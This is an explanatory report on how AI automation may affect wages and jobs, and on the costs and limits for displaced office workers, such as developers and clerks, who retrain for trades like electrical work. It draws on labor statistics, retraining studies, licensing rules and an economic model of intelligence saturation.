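Workers who keep their jobs may still see their pay change. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the direction of the change depends on which tasks machines take over. If machines do the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay rises. If machines do the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls, although employment may grow.

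They illustrate this with two clerical jobs that looked much alike 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them the difficult reconciliations. Their pay rose 39 percent, and employment fell 32 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left mostly counting and stocking shelves. Their pay fell 13 percent, and employment rose 175 percent.

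The rise in accounting clerks' average pay did not help those who lost their jobs. Part of the rise may have come from less skilled, lower-paid clerks leaving, which would increase the average even if nobody got a raise.

Autor and Thompson tested the argument on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each occupation required by how specialized the vocabulary in its task descriptions was. Pay rose by 18 percent when required expertise rose by one standard deviation, and fell proportionally when expertise fell. Apart from changes in expertise, losing tasks tends to reduce both pay and employment.

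AI could raise or lower software developers' pay. If AI writes routine code while people design the systems and decide what to build, fewer people will qualify and those who do will earn more. If AI also does the design, and developers mainly describe what they want and check that it works, many more people could do the job for less pay. A fall of 18 percent would take the median developer's pay to about $111,500, still 76 percent more than the median electrician's.

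Automating basic coding can also affect junior and senior developers differently, because it is a routine chore for a senior engineer but a junior developer's main skill. That would fit the ADP data, in which employment fell among young workers but not older ones. Base pay, however, has changed little with exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may be canceling each other out or that pay is slow to adjust. Their data also exclude bonuses and stock, where cuts might come first.

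A plumber's job can change in the same ways. Besides fixing pipes, she diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies, schedules visits and explains problems to customers. If AI handles the ordering and scheduling, she can spend more of the day on skilled work and probably earn more. But if AI can diagnose a leak through a phone camera and guide a novice through the repair, more people could do the job. An 18 percent fall in pay would take the median plumber from $63,800 to about $52,300, barely above the median for all workers.

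Trade pay could therefore fall even if robots never do the physical work. Licensing would slow the change, because most states require a license to do plumbing work unsupervised, and a novice using AI on a phone would still have to earn one.

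## How much displaced workers lose when they change occupation

From 2023 through 2025, 3.3 million people in the United States lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). Another 18.3 percent were looking for work, and 15.7 percent had left the labor force.

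About half of the people who lost a full-time job and found another earned less than before, compared with 38 percent in the previous survey, which covered job losses from 2021 to 2023. The shares in the table come from headcounts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* and cover people who had found full-time work and reported their old pay.

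| Industry of lost job | Earned less than before | Earned at least 20% less |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 51% | 27% |
| Construction | 60% | 38% |
| Manufacturing | 56% | 33% |
| Financial activities | 52% | 29% |
| Professional and business services | 43% | 30% |

For the information sector, the first figure would be 40 percent and the second 2 percent, but both estimates are probably based on fewer than 20 respondents. The sector's reemployment rate is just as hard to interpret, because it was 76.8 percent in 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 4. Long-tenured displaced workers by industry and class of worker*, and 47.1 percent two years earlier. Workers displaced from professional and technical services, the industry group that includes law, accounting and computer systems design, did worse in 2026, when 59.4 percent had jobs and 31.0 percent were unemployed.

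Reemployment rates were similar across occupations, at 69.2 percent for sales and office workers, 67.4 percent for construction, maintenance and farm workers, and 65.3 percent for managers and professionals. The differences are too small to be statistically meaningful. In the previous survey, construction workers had done clearly worse than office and administrative staff, with 54.2 percent reemployed compared with 68.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job*, 2024). So experience in a trade hasn't reliably made it easier to find work after a layoff.

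Age made a bigger difference. Among people aged 25 to 54, 72.9 percent were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

The survey understates losses because it compares dollar amounts without adjusting for inflation and can't measure the raises people would have received if they had kept their jobs. Its published tables also don't match old occupations with new ones, so readers can't tell whether the people who took large pay cuts were the ones who changed occupation.

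### Workers in occupations that technology shrank

Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels addressed some of these gaps in April 2026. They identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, then used long-running government surveys to follow more than 20,000 people born in the 1950s, 1960s or 1980s. They compared people who lost jobs in the shrinking occupations with people who lost jobs in more stable ones and people who never lost a job.

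Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that technology-displaced workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and that their loss of real earnings on reemployment was over 3 percentage points larger. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of workers who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if a technology-displaced worker started on $61,860 and would otherwise have seen their pay rise 20 percent over the decade, it would rise only about 10 percent, leaving them earning about $6,200 a year less by the end.

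Mei and Rindels attribute the initial loss mainly to occupational downgrading, or taking a job that uses less of one's skill and pays less. Displaced workers tended to move into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and skill with people. The technology that eliminated their old jobs had also reduced what other employers would pay for the same skills.

The losses were about half as large for workers who were young, college-educated or living in cities, because they changed occupations more readily and often moved into more analytical work. A typical software developer fits that description better than a typical bookkeeper.

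Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The extra wage growth makes up only a fifth of the 10-point gap in wage growth, and some of it may reflect the kind of person who signs up for training. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that Mei and Rindels found retrained workers tended to move up into jobs with "higher abstract content" that complemented information technology. Few apprenticeships in the building trades fit that description, so the finding supports retraining in general more than a move into manual work.

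### Long-term losses in earnings records

Academic studies that use official earnings records have found larger losses than Goldman did. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan set the pattern for this research with a 1993 study of quarterly earnings in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. They compared people who had worked at least six years for one firm and left while it was cutting much of its workforce with similar workers who stayed in their jobs. Five years or more after leaving, the displaced workers still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise.

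Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how much pay men lost over the 20 years after losing their jobs in mass layoffs. The men had worked for at least three years at the firm that laid them off, which had 50 or more employees. With later losses discounted at 5 percent a year, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

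Goldman's smaller figures may be consistent with these. Both academic studies left out people who had been with their employer only a short time, and such people usually lose less. Goldman's surveys followed people from youth, many of whom lost jobs early in their careers.

The academic estimates also cover everyone who lost a job in a mass layoff, including people who found the same kind of work elsewhere. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured how quickly each occupation's requirements were changing by the growth in demand for computer and software skills in online job advertisements between 2007 and 2017. They combined this measure with the government's survey of displaced workers, which records earnings and occupation before and after job loss. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most, and technological change accounted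 for 45 percent of the average fall in earnings after job loss.

### Why changing occupation costs more

Experienced workers earn part of their pay for knowledge that only their occupation uses. A developer who knows a large payment system well can use some of that knowledge at another software firm, but very little of it on a building site. An experienced electrician who moved into software would likewise be able to use very little of their knowledge of electrical work.

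Braxton and Taska's results fit this explanation. The extra losses in fast-changing occupations came from workers who switched to a different occupation, according to the Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*. For example, a drafter who loses his job after 20 years of producing flat plans may find that employers still hire drafters but now require three-dimensional modeling. He can still use his knowledge of buildings at the sales desk of a lumber yard, but the change in technology has left him earning less.

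Some of the measured gap between workers who switch occupations and those who stay probably reflects earlier differences between the two groups. Workers with the best records are more likely to get an offer in their old occupation, so those who leave it may have had weaker prospects to begin with.

Whether the new job demands more or less skill can matter as much as the change of occupation itself. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite research by Frank Neffke and colleagues on displaced workers who changed occupation. Those who moved to jobs that demanded more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. A call-center agent who trains as an electrician is moving to a more demanding job, since it takes years to learn instead of weeks.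 A developer who becomes an electrician also moves into skilled work, but it uses few of the skills that earned her a high salary.

The evidence on education is mixed. One US study in Manning and Aguirre's review found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their earnings, while high school dropouts lost only 3 percent, because graduates had more training tied to their old employer. A Swedish study and Goldman both found smaller losses among better-educated workers. A degree seems to help people find new work, but graduates also have more pay to lose.

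### How well exposed workers retrain

The best recent US evidence on retraining comes from programs funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received occupational training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations.

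That result supports the basic idea behind the advice to learn a trade, which is to move away from work that AI can do. In an earlier version of the study, Hyman and colleagues similarly found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than highly exposed trainees as a whole.

The method is stronger than simply comparing trainees with everyone else. The earlier version matched about 108,000 periods of training with job seekers from the same broad occupation who left the program in the same year and had similar backgrounds. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, which reduces the chance that the most motivated applicants select themselves. But the earnings data cover only three quarters after training, which is too short to tell whether the gains last. The main analysis also excludes anyone without earnings in every quarter studied. The gains were concentrated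 in years when employers were unusually short of workers.

Few of these trainees resembled software developers. The most common highly exposed jobs among them were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to a Harvard Gazette interview about the study (2025). The trainees had earned an average of about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, or roughly $60,000 today. The results therefore apply fairly well to a support worker but are little evidence about someone who earns twice as much.

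A broader study of the same programs, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), is less encouraging. It analyzed 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were complete enough, 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Few moved into less routine work, and older participants did worse. The study left out people with no earnings afterwards, so the true results were probably worse.

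The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Only about 5 percent of participants in the broader study received retraining, while Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on the people who received it. Retraining may work well for a small group and still do little for the workforce as a whole, because the programs mostly help people find their next job.

Apprenticeships had the best results of any program that Jacobs and Canedy examined, but they make up just 2 percent of the training. That would be about 4,000 of the roughly 200,000 people who receive training vouchers each year, across all occupations. Many more people enter apprenticeships directly through employers and unions, and some of them must come from office jobs. Nobody seems to have published a count of office workers who became electricians, plumbers or welders, so claims about how common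 the switch is rest on anecdotes.

### Savings, age and local jobs

Whether someone can retrain depends partly on things other than pay. Manning and Aguirre built an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It gives equal weight to savings that workers can spend quickly, the share of workers under 55, the density of jobs where they live, and how similar their skills are to those used in other occupations, especially growing ones.

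In the published version, Manning and Aguirre count 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 23.9 million are in occupations with an above-average ability to cope, and 3.3 million are in occupations with a low ability to cope, mostly clerical and administrative jobs. The January draft ranked software testers above 97 percent of workers in ability to cope, but general office clerks above only 22 percent and most secretaries above only 14 percent. Electricians had low exposure and a strong ability to cope.

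The people with the most savings to live on during an apprenticeship are often those who would lose the most by becoming electricians. Clerks would gain more from the change, but they have less money saved to live on while they wait for a place. A general office clerk would take only a small pay cut as a first-year apprentice, but she would lose $22,500 in wages if she first had to wait six months without pay.

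Older workers also have less time to earn back the cost of training. One study in the review found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44. Another found that older workers lost more than twice as much of their earnings as younger ones.

Location affects how easily displaced workers can stay in their occupation. In the draft, the shares of exposed workers with a low ability to cope were highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff. A laid-off secretary in a large city can apply to thousands of other employers, but in a small capital the nearest comparable job may be in the same state government that laid her off. Moving for work can mean selling a house or uprooting a family.

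### Two moves into electrical work

Suppose a software developer earning $135,980 and a computer user support specialist earning $61,860 both lose their jobs and become electricians. Each starts an apprenticeship immediately and is paid on the scale from the lifetime comparison, which reaches the electricians' median in the sixth year. The table compares that pay with their old salaries in today's dollars.

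| Year | Pay in the trade | Developer's loss or gain | Support worker's loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42,000 | −$93,980 | −$19,860 |
| 2 | $46,000 | −$89,980 | −$15,860 |
| 3 | $50,000 | −$85,980 | −$11,860 |
| 4 | $54,000 | −$81,980 | −$7,860 |
| 5 | $58,000 | −$77,980 | −$3,860 |
| Total, years 1–5 | $250,000 | −$429,900 | −$59,300 |
| Each later year | $63,190 | −$72,790 | +$1,330 |

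The developer's pay falls by 69 percent in the first year and is still 54 percent below her old salary after training. Over ten years she earns about $794,000 less than if she had kept her job. The support worker's pay falls by 32 percent in the first year, but after training it is 2 percent higher than before.

At median pay, though, the support worker would need almost 45 years to make up the $59,300. Working five hours of overtime a week after qualifying would cut that to under five years. On a union scale like Detroit's, which passes $50 an hour by graduation, the support worker would come out far ahead, but the developer would still earn about $32,000 a year less than before.

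Adding up 20 years of shortfalls, with the same 5 percent discount rate that Davis and von Wachter use, makes these losses comparable to their estimates. The developer loses about seven years of her old pay, five times the average loss for men laid off in a good economy. The support worker loses about 0.7 years of pay, half that average. Actual losses would be larger, because few people start an apprenticeship immediately after a layoff.

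The old salary is the right comparison for measuring how much a displaced worker has lost. But the old job no longer exists, so a worker deciding whether to enter a trade needs to compare the trade's pay with the fallback wage, which is the pay in the best other job still open to them.

If the developer's best alternative paid $50,980, the median for all US workers, the apprenticeship would put her ahead during the sixth year. If she could still get a programming job at 25 percent less than her old salary, the average long-term loss in the Pennsylvania study, she would earn about $102,000. That is $39,000 a year more than the median electrician earns, and she would not have to spend years on apprentice pay. If she took the support specialist's job at $61,860, the trade would pay slightly more from the sixth year, but not enough to make up for the five years of training.

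A 25 percent loss would leave the support worker earning about $46,400. An apprentice earns nearly that much in the second year and more from the third, so entering the trade would be better than this worker's typical outcome after a layoff.

Someone who enters the trade at 45 and works until 65 would earn an average of $59,900 a year, including the apprenticeship. For someone who enters at 55, the average falls to $56,600. An office job that pays more than this is better financially, even if it pays much less than the old one. Many displaced developers could probably still find such a job, unless AI has eliminated most office work similar to theirs.

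Other trades can be quicker to enter, but their starting pay is similar. Kiplinger's *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis* puts entry-level pay in heating and air conditioning at $20 to $25 an hour in many areas, or about $42,000 to $52,000 a year.

### If many office occupations shrink at once

Past averages could understate future losses for two reasons. First, most of the evidence comes from periods when only some occupations were shrinking. A developer laid off in 2010 could look for work in testing, data analysis or technical support, but AI now threatens all of these. Manning and Aguirre warn that people whose skills transfer easily today could have far fewer options if AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations. Second, the retrained workers in Goldman's study escaped automation by moving into more analytical jobs, but AI can now do much of that analysis.

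A weak economy could make these losses even larger. Davis and von Wachter's estimate doubled when unemployment was high. Mei and Rindels found that a recession added about three weeks to the extra time technology-displaced workers spent unemployed, and raised their risk of losing work again by 5 percentage points. If many displaced workers chose the same few trades, they could also push down pay in those trades.

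But past averages could also overstate the losses, because the best-known studies measure sudden layoffs among people who had spent years with one employer. So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring of young workers more than it has pushed out experienced ones. An occupation that shrinks this way can lose many jobs through retirements and unfilled vacancies. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues studied such slow declines in Sweden by following workers from the mid-1980s to 2013. People who had started in occupations that later declined earned only 2 to 5 percent less over the whole period than similar people in other occupations. The lowest-paid workers in each declining occupation lost about 8 to 11 percent.

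Researchers usually measure a displaced worker's loss by comparing their pay with that of similar people who kept their jobs. This method could also understate the losses caused by AI. If AI cut the pay of developers who stayed employed too, the gap between the two groups could shrink even though both earned less.

New jobs could absorb many of the displaced workers. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million US workers over ten years, according to the Miami Herald. The economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and eliminates 29 million, so creating 5 percent more would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over ten years. Briggs also warns that unemployment would rise faster if the losses came early in the decade. The calculation covers the number of jobs but not their pay. A developer who took a new job at the national median wage would count as reabsorbed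 even though her pay had fallen by 63 percent.

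## Whether the trades could take in displaced office workers without pay falling

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million US workers over ten years. That is more than twice the 6.4 million people who now work in all construction and extraction occupations. The trades could not take in most of these displaced workers at any wage. They could take in a small share, but the trades are small enough that even this could lower pay.

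In March, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) forecast that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, or about 11 million people by Wallace's count in April. By July, the bank's economist Joseph Briggs had raised the forecast to 9 percent, as he explained on a Goldman Sachs podcast. He assumes AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. In the past, each 1 percent productivity gain from technology has displaced up to 0.6 percent of workers, so a 15 percent gain would displace up to 9 percent.

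Fifteen million displaced workers over ten years is 1.5 million a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 72,700 openings a year for electricians. If one in 20 of the displaced workers chose electrical work, they would fill every opening and leave none for school-leavers. With the earlier forecast of 11 million, one in 15 would be enough.

Most openings for electricians arise because somebody leaves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of electricians to grow 9 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 821,000 to 896,900, which is only about 7,600 new jobs a year. About 5.3 million people work in computer and mathematical occupations. If a tenth of them became electricians and nobody else applied, they would fill every opening for more than seven years, or the newly created jobs alone for about 70 years.

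The construction and extraction trades as a whole have roughly 650,000 openings a year, though many are for laborers, roofers and others who earn less than electricians. Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, expects rising demand for power to create about 500,000 net new US jobs by 2030, some of them for engineers. Even if displaced workers took all 500,000 jobs, that would cover only four months of displacement at Briggs's rate.

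Briggs's figure of 15 million counts people who have to change jobs, not those who stay out of work, and most of them will probably look for other office jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over are taking about five weeks longer to find work, and that their new jobs tend to be exposed to AI too. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, said on the same podcast as Briggs that he expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years.

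Who gets displaced matters as well as how many. 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, a Chinese-language account of Goldman's October research, reports that employment in 25 occupations hit especially hard by technology, such as photo processing and typing, fell by an average of 25 percent in five years. This was mostly because more people left or lost their jobs, not because hiring slowed. If AI follows that pattern, many of the people considering a trade will be in mid-career. So far, though, AI has mainly reduced the hiring of young workers. If that continues, many will be young and will compete with school-leavers for the same apprenticeships.

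### What limits entry, and whom the limits protect

An apprenticeship is a job, so the number of places depends on how many trainees contractors want to employ. Srikanth and colleagues followed construction apprentices, about 30,000 of whom started each year. The true total is higher, because the data don't cover every program and some contractors train people outside the registered system. But the number of places would have to multiply before the trades could train even a few percent of Briggs's 1.5 million a year.

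Contractors can't expand training quickly, because qualified electricians have to supervise the apprentices. Many states cap the number of apprentices per qualified electrician, often at one or two. With a cap of one, 164,000 more apprentices would need as many more supervisors, equal to a fifth of everyone now in the trade, including current apprentices.

Most states also require electricians to pass a test on the electrical code before they can work unsupervised. Experience in construction or the military can shorten the apprenticeship, but office experience generally can't. Electricians also need color vision to identify wires, and about 8 percent of men have red-green color blindness.

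Many people who do get into the trades soon leave. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 83 percent of construction firms reported losing at least some new field workers within their first 90 days. The most common reason firms gave was that the work differed from what recruits had expected, followed by its physical demands and the travel or hours. A former accountant who took the job because she had no other offer might be even more likely to quit.

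Location is another obstacle. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) finds that data center work is concentrated in hubs such as Virginia and Texas, where it strains regional markets for labor and supplies. A laid-off office worker in Illinois would have to move, or live away from home, to benefit from the shortage there.

These limits protect the pay of people who already have a license. Bernt Bratsberg and Oddbjørn Raaum found evidence of this in Norway, where immigration into construction rose sharply in the 2000s. Many immigrants entered unlicensed trades, such as painting, but few entered licensed ones, such as electrical work. Pay grew more slowly in the unlicensed trades.

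In the United States, licensing would steer displaced office workers toward welding, carpentry and general labor, which mostly don't require a license. Pay in those trades would come under pressure first. Licensing keeps electricians' pay up, but it also means that most office workers couldn't count on earning that much. If states relaxed the requirements, more people could become electricians, but electricians' pay would be more likely to fall.

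### Whether there is a shortage to fill

Newcomers would lower pay less if the trades were badly short of workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the construction industry would need 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. These are forecasts of the workers needed for planned building, not counts of vacant jobs.

Similar forecasts have not held up well. The same group said that construction would need about 501,000 additional workers in 2024 and 439,000 in 2025. But the group's chief economist, Anirban Basu, told Construction Owners that the industry hired fewer people in those two years than in any two-year period since 2015–2016. Vacancies were also falling, which suggests that firms wanted fewer workers than the forecasts implied, and not just that they couldn't find enough. ForConstructionPros' *Construction Job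 Openings Fall to Lowest Level in Nearly a Decade* put openings at 188,000 in August 2025, down 116,000 from a year earlier.

Vacancies have since recovered. Phillips (2026), in *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October*, reports 259,000 open construction jobs at the end of October 2026, 32 percent more than a year earlier. That was 3 percent of all construction jobs. The vacancy rate across all US employers was around 4 percent in late 2025, so construction does not look unusually short of workers.

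The monthly figures are noisy, so a headline based on a single month can support either side. FRED's *Job Openings* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows the job openings rate in construction rising from 2.3 percent in October 2025 to 3.4 percent in November, then falling to 2.4 percent by February. Openings also fell 16.5 percent between September and October 2026.

Other evidence points to a real shortage of certain workers. Contractors laid off only 99,000 people in August 2026, the fewest in any month since records began in 2000 (Glass Magazine, *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August*, 2026). Basu attributed the combination of few openings and few layoffs to weak homebuilding alongside busy data center sites that are short of certain trades. Nearly 200,000 construction workers quit in September, the most in over three years (Phillips, *Nearly 200K construction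 workers quit in September*, 2026), and people usually quit when they expect to find something better.

Construction unemployment was 3.6 percent in October, below the national 4.1 percent, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). But October is a good month for building, and the rate had been 5 percent the previous December.

The most dramatic figures come from the contractors' survey, in which 87 percent of firms had openings for craft workers and 81 percent of those seeking electricians struggled to find them. These shares are compatible with a vacancy rate of 3 percent, because a firm with 200 workers and one opening and a firm that is short of 50 workers each count once. Over the year, 37 percent of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5 percent, slightly more than the 34 percent that had expanded by that much. Among firms with more than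 $500 million in revenue, however, 79 percent had expanded.

Half the firms said the available candidates lacked skills, certificates or licenses. Many of the vacancies are therefore for people who are already qualified, and a displaced office worker couldn't fill one for years. The association also uses the survey to argue for more public money for training and for legal routes for foreign workers, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage.

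Pay should rise unusually fast where workers are scarce. Pay for data center trades has done so in the busiest states, but pay for electricians nationally had not, at least up to May 2025. Together with the vacancy data, this suggests a shortage of experienced workers in particular trades and places rather than a general shortage of workers.

In *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026), Macrina Wilkins of the contractors' association argues that higher pay can't solve the shortage of electricians because it only moves the same workers between employers. That is mostly true over the length of a single project, since training takes four or five years. Over a decade, better pay can attract apprentices and persuade older electricians to retire later. If office workers were already lining up for apprenticeships, contractors would have less need to raise pay.

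Immigration policy could open up more trade jobs. Wilkins estimates that foreign-born workers hold about a third of construction trade jobs, and 12 percent of firms in the survey said workers had left or failed to appear because of actual or rumored enforcement. If a tenth of the foreign-born workers left, they would vacate roughly 200,000 jobs. Many would be in roofing, drywall and other physically hard, unlicensed work, which few former office workers are likely to want.

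### How far an inflow could push down pay

Suppose 164,200 displaced office workers, equal to 20 percent of current electricians, joined the trade on top of the usual recruits. How much pay would fall depends on how easily employers and customers would find work for them. Economists don't seem to have measured this for US electricians, so the example uses two estimates from broader groups of workers.

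The milder estimate comes from George Borjas, who compared US workers with different levels of education and experience over several decades. He found that when immigration increased the number of workers in a group by 10 percent, the group's pay fell by 3 to 4 percent.

The harsher estimate comes from studies of how employers respond to wages, which find that employers cut jobs by very roughly 0.5 percent when wages rise by 1 percent. At that rate, wages would have to fall by 2 percent for employers to take on 1 percent more workers. If pay falls by e percent for each 1 percent increase in workers, a 20 percent increase would bring the median to $63,190 × 1.2^(−e).

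| | Mild response (e = 0.4) | Strong response (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians' median after a 20 percent inflow | $58,700 (−7%) | $43,900 (−31%) |
| Extra electricians needed to cut the median to that of user support ($61,860) | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Extra electricians needed to cut it to that of customer service ($44,770) | 1.1 million | 154,000 |

With the mild response, electrical work would still pay much more than customer service, but less than user support. With the strong response, an electrician would earn slightly less than a customer service representative does now, so almost no one would still get a raise by changing careers. Only about 1 percent of Goldman's figure of 15 million displaced workers would be enough to have that effect.

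The strong response probably overstates how much a slow inflow would lower pay. Many of the studies behind it measure what individual firms do while their output stays the same. Over several years, cheaper electricians would lead customers to order more wiring, and contractors would buy more vans and tools. If the inflow took ten years and the usual recruits only replaced people who left, the Bureau's projected 9 percent growth in jobs would also absorb nearly half of it. Pay would then be 4 percent lower with the mild response and 17 percent lower with the strong one.

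A sudden inflow would be harder to absorb. Companies have tended to save automation layoffs for recessions, as Briggs told Lichtenberg, and recessions are also when builders cancel projects and cut apprentices. In that case, displaced workers would arrive when the trades had the fewest openings.

Displaced office workers would start on apprentice pay, so today's median is a poor guide to what they would earn. Apprentice pay is usually a percentage of the qualified rate and would fall along with it. A first-year wage of $42,000 would become about $39,000 with the mild response and $29,000 with the strong one.

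The inflow would also lower the median even if no electrician took a pay cut. Adding 164,200 apprentices, all paid less than the present median, would move the median down to today's 40th percentile, or roughly $58,500, almost exactly where a 7 percent pay cut would put it. To tell whether newcomers had lowered pay, one would need to follow the same electricians over time or compare people with the same experience.

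### A model of workers moving into physical jobs

The inflow example covers a single trade and leaves out AI's effects on the rest of the economy. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu model both together. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which covers work that must be done in person. Electricians, surgeons and classroom teachers all belong to the physical sector.

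Total output Y depends on physical output P and intelligence output I:

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on physical output, and ρ sets how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67. An elasticity below 1 makes the two sectors complements, meaning that more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other, just as a house with perfect plans still needs someone to wire it.

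With their weight of 0.2 on physical output, and P fixed at 1, more intelligence adds less and less:

| Intelligence output (I) | Total output (Y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 |

Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. However much AI there is, the shortage of physical output eventually holds back the total.

Each sector has its own production function. Physical output combines equipment (K_P) and workers (L_P), with a weight α_P of 0.7 on equipment:

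P = [α_P × K_P^ρ + (1 − α_P) × L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is again 0.6, so equipment can't easily replace workers. Intelligence output combines AI capital (K_I), which is roughly computing power adjusted for better software, with the workers still in that sector (L_I):

I = [a^(1−r) × K_I^r + (1 − a)^(1−r) × L_I^r]^(θ/r)

The variable a is the share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over, and it rises from 0 to 1 as automation proceeds. The parameter r is 0.55, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2.2, so intelligence tasks can replace one another fairly easily. The exponent θ is 0.94, so doubling all the inputs slightly less than doubles intelligence output.

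In the model, workers move freely between the sectors. If physical jobs paid more, people would switch until the two wages were equal, so everyone earns the same wage.

Automation affects the wage for physical work in two ways. The scale effect raises it, because AI increases intelligence output, which makes physical work more valuable. Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a restaurant where AI handles the marketing and food purchases so that the staff can be as productive as possible. The reallocation effect lowers the wage, because people who leave the intelligence sector crowd into physical jobs and share a limited stock of equipment.

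With the baseline values, the wage is proportional to (Y / L_P)^1.67. It rises when total output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers and falls when output grows by less. The table shows the solutions to the equations at several levels of automation, with no growth in equipment or AI capital. Output and wages start at 100.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage |
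|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 43% | 279 | 129 |
| 30% | 60% | 392 | 134 |
| 50% | 71% | 463 | 131 |
| 70% | 81% | 517 | 126 |
| 90% | 93% | 560 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 |

Over the first tenth of automation, output nearly triples while the physical workforce grows to about 2.4 times its original size, so wages rise. Between half and full automation, output grows by 25 percent but the physical workforce grows by 41 percent, so wages fall.

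The economy is already partway along this path. Kording and Marinescu roughly guess that earlier computing had automated about 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. Under the equations, wages would rise only another 2 percent from their 2018 level before peaking, and full automation would leave them about 18 percent below that level.

### What changes when AI keeps growing

The fall in wages depends on holding AI capital fixed while AI takes over more tasks. Kording and Marinescu also let AI capital grow while automation goes from zero to complete in five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold over that period, and wages rise throughout the transition, then level off after AI takes over the last intelligence task. Growth in AI capital adds to the scale effect without displacing any workers, so it outweighs the crowding.

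If AI capital doubles only every 24 months, growing less than sixfold in five years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. They fall only if AI grows slowly and the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is also higher, 1.33 instead of 0.6, so that virtual services can easily replace physical ones. In that case, wages start growing again after full automation and never level off, because physical output no longer limits total output.

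Since AI capital is growing quickly, these results are more encouraging for manual workers than the baseline. But neither version is a forecast, because Kording and Marinescu chose the weights on equipment and physical output to illustrate a wage path that rises and then falls. If the weight on physical output is 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise all the way to full automation even without growth in AI capital. The elasticity of 0.6 comes from research on capital and labor in US manufacturing, because nobody has measured how easily intelligence output can replace physical output.

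The sizes of the changes are not realistic either. At the baseline values, unlimited AI would raise wages to more than seven times their level without automation. The model is more useful for showing what determines whether wages rise or fall.

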